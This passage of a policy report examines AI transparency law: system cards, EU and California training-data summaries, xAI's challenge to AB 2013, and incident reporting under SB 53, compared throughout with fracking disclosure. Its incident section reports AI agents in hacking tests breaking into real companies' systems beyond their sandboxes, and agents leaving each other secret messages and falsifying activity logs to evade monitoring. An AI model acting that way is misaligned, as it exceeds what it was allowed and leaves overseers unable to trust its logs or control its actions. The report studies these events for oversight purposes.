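McCandlish said that disclosing the figures helped competitors but that the issue had become too important to keep them secret. Rivals do learn that Anthropic's results are possible with less computing power, but not how to achieve them. Ritchie (2026) argued in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could publish the compute used for each model right away, since they already know it. Few other items on the Transparency Index would take so little work to disclose.

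### Enforcement and federal law

In late September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models, including one in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). State officials had said that this hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Because the investigation is not over a missing or misleading card, the subpoena gives little indication of how strictly the state will enforce the publication rules.

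New York can't enforce its law until 2027. From August 2026, the AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, far more than either state can impose for one violation.

A federal law could still override the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

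Congress does not appear to have displaced the state laws since then. In October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* described frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as enacted, and a month later Ziosi and colleagues were still advising California on how to carry out SB 53. They hoped the law's results would inform federal policy. A national rule from Congress could make the state requirements a minimum or replace them with weaker ones. If it weakened them, developers would decide for themselves whether to keep publishing what was no longer required.

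## Training-data summaries in the European Union and California

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's training data only as "diverse datasets". Two laws now require developers to publish a separate summary of their training data. The EU's AI Act has required one for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect in January 2026.

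European developers must use a common template to summarize their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) justifies this mainly on the grounds that copyright holders and others need the information to exercise their legal rights. The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, which its preamble explains as "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". Open-source developers must also publish a summary.

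### What goes in each field

A developer first identifies itself, the model, the date the model reached the EU market and any existing model it builds on. The developer then gives the types of data (such as text, images or video), the amount of each, the latest collection date and the languages covered.

The amounts are very rough. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. An equally vague fracking form might list a chemical as 0.001% to 10% of the fluid. The advocacy group Open Future, which had proposed precise figures, criticized these ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

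The next part of the template covers the sources.

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites it crawled | Names and behavior of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the largest domains |
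| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
| Anything else | A description |

Finally, the developer explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model looks up to answer a question.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify. A developer who trained on 40 public text datasets of equal size, at 2.5% each, would not have to name any of them. The template bars developers from splitting a dataset to stay under the threshold.

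A developer ranks the domains it scraped by the amount of content it took and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped 5 million domains would list 500,000. Those domains might supply most of the text, but a novelist's personal site would probably be among the 4.5 million left out. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain.

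The domain list also covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. A developer that uses it has to name the archive but not the websites in it.

### No box marked "proprietary"

To protect trade secrets, the Commission's template specifies in advance which details every developer can withhold, including the exact mix of sources and the names of companies that license their data. On FracFocus, by contrast, operators could withhold any ingredient by typing "proprietary" in its field.

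This spares regulators from judging thousands of separate claims. It also lets a developer keep a detail private even when it has no real secret to protect. A newspaper that suspects a rival of selling its archive to an AI company would learn only that the company had licensed some text.

The template handles changes better than FracFocus did. Each summary must have a version number, a date and links to earlier versions. A developer that keeps training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if new data significantly changes the summary's content.

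Developers of models placed on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to publish their training-data summaries. They can leave gaps where the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as they identify and justify each gap.

### Publication picked up when enforcement neared

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they began. Most large developers published no summary in the meantime. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

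Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the count. The lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) five days after the enforcement powers began. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives a later count that includes GPT-6 Astra, so it dates from September or later.

| Count | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
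|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | Not counted |
| August 7, 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| September 2026 or later | 80 | 46 |

The rush before August looks like a response to enforcement, much like the drop in late filings after Colorado announced it would start enforcing its fracking disclosure deadlines. New model releases can't fully explain the rush, because large developers also released models in late 2025 without proper summaries, which Open Future criticized in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025).

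The missing share hasn't improved, though, at about 34% in early August and 37% in the later count. These figures are approximate because one summary can cover several models. The lab had said it would start treating some related models as separate, which would raise the number missing.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions about copyright were for developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal requests. A company that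 doesn't answer can get a second request and then a fine.

The letters may have had some effect. In early August MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the lab could find, but the later list also includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The Commission hasn't said who received its letters, so the timing could be a coincidence.

The AI Office doesn't appear to have fined anyone over a summary yet. It can order corrections and demand access to models, but the unit that evaluates them has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The European Commission said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that the office would check summaries against the template. The office will not check whether a developer trained on a particular book or article.

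### What the audits found in the summaries

Blankvoort and colleagues broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave contact details. They scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and gave important questions more weight. The checks produce one score for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it).

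| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Microsoft had not labeled its document as an AI Act summary, so the low score may be a little unfair. But some of its answers were poor regardless. One answer to the template's questions about the data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

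The large developers' later summaries were mediocre. By the later count, the lab had graded 64 summaries and given 15 an A or B for transparency, but none of those 15 came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. It gave 27 of the 64 a D or F for usefulness.

A developer could get a low grade without breaking the law, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory. A developer could also score well without disclosing much. Bria AI, for example, could do so with a short form because it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could judge whether an answer was clear and complete but not whether it was true.

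Some of the faults the lab reported in August don't depend on the scoring. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which version. The archive's contents change with each release, so publishers can't check which of their pages were included without knowing the version. Mistral left out the names of its crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

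The documents were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The Commission has no central registry, and each developer publishes in its own format. One outside project, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, has compiled the published summaries into a dataset so that people can compare them, much as SkyTruth did with FracFocus forms. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all the summaries and have developers fill them in through an online form.

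### One summary, three readers

SpeakLeash's summary for Bielik, a Polish language model, seems to be an honest attempt to follow the template. SpeakLeash made Bielik by fine-tuning a model from the French company Mistral. Bielik's training data included Polish and EU legal and administrative material and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

A Polish publisher could use the summary to find out which public datasets went into Bielik, then search them for its books. It would have to look up some details in the research papers that SpeakLeash referred to instead of describing the data fully. The publisher probably couldn't confirm that SpeakLeash had scraped its website, since the lab found no developer that named the sites it crawled.

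It would learn even less about the Mistral model that Bielik is built on. A developer that modifies someone else's model has to summarize only the data it added. If the Mistral model reached the EU market before August 2025, Mistral has until August 2027 to publish its own summary. Until then, a book could have been used to train Bielik without appearing in any public document.

A safety researcher could infer that Bielik's strengths in Polish law may not extend to other fields, such as medicine, and test the model there. The template also requires developers to name any AI models that generated training data, so the researcher could check whether Bielik had picked up their faults. The latest collection date also helps, because questions written after it can't have been in the data.

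For older test questions, the researcher would need to know whether SpeakLeash had removed them from the training data, and the template has no field for that. It also has no field specifically for dangerous but legal material, such as detailed information about pathogens. A researcher worried about biological weapons would learn more from a system card that reports tests of the model itself.

A regulator at the AI Office would start with the same document but could then ask SpeakLeash to move the missing descriptions into the summary. The regulator could also request crawler logs and download records to check SpeakLeash's answers. This is roughly the audit that the Energy Department's advisers wanted for FracFocus.

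### California's high-level summary

California has no template. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets online, covering twelve listed topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, and Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) describe most of them:

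- the sources of the data and the purpose each one serves
- the number of data points, in general ranges
- whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of it
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection is continuing
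- whether the developer used synthetic data

The bill originally called for "a description" of the data. Shen and colleagues traced how a committee changed that to a high-level summary after opponents objected to the bill's vague terms and weak protection for trade secrets. Lawmakers later added the general ranges, along with exceptions for certain uses, such as systems that operate aircraft. They didn't exempt trade secrets, so a developer's main protection is the option to give general answers.

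Developers have taken advantage of this. OpenAI posted a short document that mentions public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. They read three examples rather than conducting a systematic audit, but an author clearly can't learn from a statement as broad as Google's whether a particular book was in the data.

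AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. The attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations, but the penalty for each is far smaller than the AI Act's maximum fine, which is at least €15 million.

Private parties can sue too, but only if the missing disclosure cost them money. A photographer whose pictures are in the training data would have to show harm from the missing disclosure, not from the copying. Even then, the photographer could win only a court order or restitution, so a copyright suit would usually be a better use of the photographer's money.

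This gives developers a reason to disclose little, because a precise summary could supply evidence for a copyright suit, while a vague one risks only a small penalty.

### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, takes property without compensation, and is too vague.

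The property claim rests on trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Developers use broadly similar methods, so much of a model's advantage can come from choosing and cleaning its data well. The individual web pages may be public, but a selection of them can still be secret, just as a fracking recipe can be secret when its ingredients are known. If xAI publishes its selection and later wins in court, competitors will still have the information.

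Evidence from fracking supports this concern, since operators in Pennsylvania copied one another's fluids once they could easily read the disclosures.

xAI also argued that the law doesn't explain how consumers would use the information, leaving competitors as the real beneficiaries. Shen and colleagues favor transparency but partly agree: they found that the required disclosures fall short of most of the law's goals. If the public gains little, it is harder to justify forcing a company to speak or give up a secret.

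The law's wording makes this worse for developers, because the summary must address twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, and a company may not know how much detail "high-level" requires. A company that discloses too little risks a penalty, but it can't take back a secret once it has disclosed it.

### California's defense and the appeal

The state's basic answer is consumer protection. When legislators considered the bill, the Assembly's privacy committee argued that Californians can't make informed decisions about AI products without knowing what data went into them. Outside groups have developed the free-speech argument in the law's favor. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against government, argued in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that states should have considerable freedom to require accurate,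 useful information about commercial products.

The trade-secret claim also looks weaker because other companies have had to disclose so little. A developer can say that it used licensed books and public web pages without revealing which ones, in what proportions, or how it filtered them, which keeps most of its method secret. But relying heavily on this argument would undercut California's defense of the law, because vaguer summaries help consumers less.

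xAI's conduct in Europe is awkward for its case as well. It has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a Grok voice model, under a template that in several respects requires more detail than California does. The lab gave both a C or C+ for transparency, so xAI may have kept its most valuable information out of them. But they suggest that it can publish some kind of summary without destroying its business.

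On March 4, 2026, US District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). *When Courts Become the Regulator*, by the law firm Jones Walker, explains that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. AI Law Wiki therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as "upholding" the law. xAI could still win with more evidence about what its secrets are worth.

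xAI has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Knight Institute and a separate coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed briefs supporting California in July. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, said a decision was expected later in 2026. It isn't clear whether the court has ruled since. If it sides with xAI at this stage, California could have to stop enforcing AB 2013 against the company while the lawsuit continues, but the judge would still have to decide whether the law is constitutional.

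## Reports of AI incidents

System cards and training-data summaries describe a model around the time of its release. Anyone who wants to know what went wrong during testing or after release needs other records. Some are public databases that people or software compile mostly from news stories, so they contain only events that somebody noticed and wrote about. Others are notices that developers must send to a government office. These can cover events that no reporter has heard of, but hardly anyone outside government will read them.

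### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Most are links to news articles. Editors decide whether an article describes an incident and group together articles about the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that instead uses software to scan news from around the world for articles that seem to describe harm, or a risk of harm, from AI.

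Both collections therefore reflect what the press finds interesting. A bizarre answer from a famous chatbot may get dozens of articles, while a fault in a hospital's scheduling software may get none. The totals also rise when newspapers assign more reporters to AI, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems have become more dangerous.

Bloomberg checked FracFocus against state well lists. No comparable independent list of AI incidents exists, so nobody can say what share of incidents the databases miss.

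### What developers must report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving their frontier models. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
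4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition but gives developers less time, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. For the most capable general-purpose models, the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on severity. It then calls for an update every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

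| Rule | First deadline | Who receives the report | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | No regular publication required |
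| EU, high-risk systems | Up to 15 days | National authority | No regular publication required |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In that case the developer must tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

The EU's high-risk category covers AI in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices. An amendment postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so for now the public learns of the systems' failures mainly from the news.

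Three of California's four categories require actual harm. New York's original bill also covered events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said these could include events that had not yet hurt anyone, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The amendment replaced that wording with California's.

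In both states, developers therefore don't have to report most near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have. A near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident, so reporting it would let regulators learn about the fault before anyone got hurt.

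Enforcement also has a gap, because every developer whose model exceeds California's computing threshold must report incidents, but only large developers face fines under the law if they don't. As of January 26, 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the threshold, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

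California may also miss reports that companies file elsewhere. The Office of Emergency Services can approve a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require companies to send California anything. New York allows the same substitution but requires a copy of each report. Ohio had a similar problem when fracking companies filed on FracFocus instead of with the state, leaving the state agency without a record.

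### An empty public record in California

California does not appear to have published anything yet about the incident reports it has received. In August 2026, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page on the law from the state's emergency office (Cal OES), had a confidential portal where developers and the public could file reports, but it had no published reports or totals. The office's first summary, which the law requires it to send to the governor and the Legislature, isn't due until 2027.

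The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Even if the office confirmed that it had received none, outsiders would have trouble telling whether no incident had met the definition or a company had failed to report one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told an August 10 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

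### Security tests that reached real companies

The incidents that prompted the hearing had become public without a report to the state. AI developers routinely test how well their models can hack simulated targets. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had entered real organizations' systems during such tests.

| Date in 2026 | Who reported or confirmed it | What happened |
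|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An automated attacker had entered its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The attacker was a group of its own models |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three models had entered three organizations' systems |
| August 4 | UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in the institute's own test |
| August | Meta | A model had entered another company's systems |
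| September 9 | Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in January |
| September | Google | Gemini had entered three companies' systems |

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, went public first. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI deserves credit for explaining its role, but it could not have kept the whole event quiet.

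Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose. It began checking its own tests on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day it had found the three cases, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organizations the company had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the disclosure on July 30, the day it was made, so a news-based database could have included the cases only from then on.

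Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the British case, which differs from the others because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported Google's. KQED had warned in July that silence from Google, Meta and other developers didn't mean they'd had no such incidents, and within about two months Google and Meta had each confirmed at least one.

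The press revealed at least one other case. According to Mission Local, Reuters in early September linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

### Did any law require these disclosures?

No law at the time required the companies to tell the public, according to KQED. California requires companies to disclose data breaches when they are hacked themselves, but that is little help if the victim doesn't know it was hacked.

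It is less clear whether OpenAI had to tell the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face case "did not meet the threshold". KQED explained this by saying that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to deception, the fourth category, and only in tests designed to bring deception out, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

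There is also some evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This closely resembles evading a developer's monitoring.

The state's position is stronger on the last condition, that the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to risks of mass casualties or enormous property damage, while the agents broke into one company to get the answers to a test. But the condition concerns the risk that the behavior reveals, not the damage it did, and agents that can coordinate an attack and hide it from their developer could do much worse. Snow's reading may still be right. The law is unclear enough that a company could privately reach the same conclusion and never tell anyone.

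The argument for a duty is weaker for Anthropic's three July cases. The company reported no injuries and said it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. SB 53 may not have covered the models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the law's computing threshold. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta cases triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

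New York's law was not yet in force, and its identical definition would probably have given the same result. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, so some of the cases may have required a confidential notice to the AI Office. That would depend on how serious the harm was and whether the rules covered the models involved, some of which were unreleased. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this doesn't establish that it filed such a notice.

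State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have revealed such incidents sooner.

### A deadline that starts with discovery

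California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident. If SB 53 had covered the cases that Anthropic identified on July 24, the company would have had until August 8 to report them. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 27, the day Anthropic notified its testing partner and the affected organizations.

Neither deadline would have helped between April and July, when nobody knew about the incident. The January case took even longer to discover. Anthropic explained that its first search, which covered about 141,000 test runs, had missed a set of transcripts. It found them in August while preparing records for METR to review.

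The July search found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had none to report. Totals from mandatory reports can therefore make a careless developer look safer than a careful one. Similarly, early FracFocus data provided more information about companies that volunteered than about those that didn't.

OpenAI proposed a partial remedy in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked California to require developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Requiring developers to look for incidents would be a bigger change than shortening the deadline. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so its support for stricter rules is notable, although a large company can afford monitoring more easily than a small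 competitor.

Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It let the outside investigators examine only the period from June 26 through July 13, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. The public got a detailed account of the agents' actions but not of what OpenAI knew in May.

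California has since moved toward stronger oversight. In September, Newsom signed a law creating a system for certifying independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In December, he was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026). But an executive order can't change SB 53's definition of an incident. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

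### Matching the harm to the product

FracFocus records what goes into a well, and operators report spills separately to the states. This works when the two records share some details. Bonetti and colleagues could study spills alongside fracking because they could match the two by place and date. After the Monroe County fire, responders knew which products were on the pad, so they could ask Halliburton what was in GasPerm 1000.

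For AI, the most useful shared detail would be the model's name and version. SB 53 requires the state's reporting system to collect the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't specifically require the model's name. Most developers would presumably include it in the description, but the yearly summary will be anonymous. The EU's Code calls for more, including the model's involvement, the chain of events and the root cause. The AI Office, but not the public, could compare such a report with the technical documents it can request.

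Suppose California's first summary lists four cases of models deceiving their developers but doesn't name the models. Readers won't be able to tell whether the cases involved four models or just one, or check the relevant system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model could evade monitoring when testers pushed it to. If one of the four cases involved Astra, the card had given a useful warning. If all four involved models whose cards reported no such problem, the developers' tests had missed something important.

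It can't give an incident rate either. Four incidents would be a much higher rate for a model with a few thousand users than for one with a hundred million.

Even if an incident report names the models involved, the unreleased ones may have no public documentation, because a system card normally comes with a release. The attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, and one of Anthropic's three models was for internal research only. The fracking equivalent would be a spill of an experimental additive that no operator had yet pumped into a well, so no FracFocus form listed it.

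Even for released models, the card may describe a different setup from the one customers use. Anthropic ran its tests without the filters and monitoring it normally adds, and said those safeguards would have blocked the behavior. A chemical is the same substance after it spills, but a model's behavior depends heavily on its instructions, its tools and what it can connect to. An incident report would also need to describe these for a fair comparison with the card.

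There are good reasons to keep some incident information private, at least at first. The California Legislature found that releasing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organizations its models had entered. But SB 53's exemption of these reports from public-records law has no end date, so a report could stay secret long after the developer has fixed the problem and the victims have recovered.

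Keeping reports anonymous will also be difficult with so few companies. If only two or three developers must report, even a count of incidents with a short description could reveal who was involved, so the state may publish very little.

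## Which design lessons carry over to AI, and which do not

An AI developer can meet SB 53's publication requirement by posting a system card on its own website. The law doesn't require the developer to send California a copy, so the state may have no record of when a card appeared or what it originally contained. Most states that had operators report to FracFocus had the same problem, because they received neither a copy of the form nor a notice that it had been filed.

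### A dated copy for the state

Texas avoided this by requiring operators to send the state a copy. New York will have a similar requirement for AI from January 2027. Under the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state and renew the statement at least every two years. The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file and must publish a list of developers that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

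The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but not its models. The office that administers the act can ask for more and could probably require a copy of each system card. The lesson of keeping dated copies carries over almost unchanged, because a dated copy is useful whatever the document describes, and AI developers publish far fewer documents than oil companies file.

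A copy of the published model cards can't show which models never had one. Bloomberg found the wells missing from FracFocus by checking state well records, but AI has no comparable list of models. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change which models and developers SB 53 covers, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. The current threshold is hard for outsiders to check because most developers keep their training compute secret.

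### Secrecy claims that someone can reject

Colorado required fracking companies to justify their trade-secret claims, but 89% of the state's disclosure forms still contained at least one. Companies rarely made such claims under the federal emergency-planning law, which lets anyone challenge a claim and requires EPA to rule on it. California and New York require AI developers to explain their redactions, but no official has to approve the explanation, and the secrecy never expires. Developers have to keep the unredacted text for only five years, after which they could delete it and nobody could check whether the secret had been genuine.

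New York State Senate bill *S. 10373*, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would have an outside verifier read the unredacted documents each year and report whether the redactions met the law's conditions. Experience with fracking disclosure suggests that this check would matter more than asking developers for longer explanations.

The ten-year limit on secrecy claims under federal chemical law would be too long for AI. Developers often replace a model within months, and rivals may discover the same training method within a year or two. But details of a security weakness can be dangerous for as long as anyone runs the model. A sensible rule might end trade-secret redactions after two years and require developers to review security redactions whenever they fix a weakness or withdraw a model.

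### Ingredients without the recipe

FracFocus's systems approach protected recipes, but most operators kept withholding ingredients unless the law required them to name them all. The EU's training-data template has a similar weakness because it protects a developer's recipe without requiring a full list of sources.

A full list of training data sources would also be less useful than a full list of fracking chemicals. A doctor can look up methanol without knowing which additive contained it, but a safety researcher learns little from knowing that a model trained on Common Crawl. A complete list could also reveal much of how a developer builds its models, because much of its skill lies in choosing data.

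Test results are easier to separate from trade secrets. A developer can publish how often a model failed a safety test without explaining how it trained the model, so "trade secret" is a weak excuse for withholding a failure rate.

### Fields that mean the same thing everywhere

Open-FF had to merge more than 80 spellings of Halliburton because FracFocus let operators type the name themselves. This problem is bigger in AI documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names, so a program that looked only for a section called "Intended use" would miss most of it.

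*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues) proposed that AI documents should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Current documents are far from comparable. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the law lists topics without setting a format. New York's law also lists topics without setting a format, though its new office could write one.

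Neither state requires developers to keep old versions of a card. SB 53 is stricter about large developers' frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Extending that rule to system cards would be easy, and would have preserved the HealthBench scores that OpenAI corrected and the passage that Anthropic replaced.

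### Enforcement, and the outsiders who prompt it

The number of late fracking forms in Colorado fell sharply after the state announced that it would enforce its deadlines, and AI developers published many more training-data summaries as the EU's enforcement date approached. Nothing similar has happened with SB 53. In September 2026, California's attorney general said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His statement is less likely to change behavior than Colorado's announcement, which told operators what the state would enforce and when it would start.

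Deadlines are also easier to enforce than standards of quality, because anyone can see that a form is 40 days late, but judging whether a risk summary is adequate takes expertise. Enforcement will probably produce more AI documents before it produces better ones, as it has so far in Europe.

Outside groups can help by finding violations, as they did with Colorado's missing chemical lists. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in a similar complaint in September that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, but hadn't done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

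If that promise is part of OpenAI's framework, breaking it could be illegal, because SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The rule gives watchdogs something specific to check without access to the model. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, although the 30-day rule should at least reveal when a developer drops a promise.

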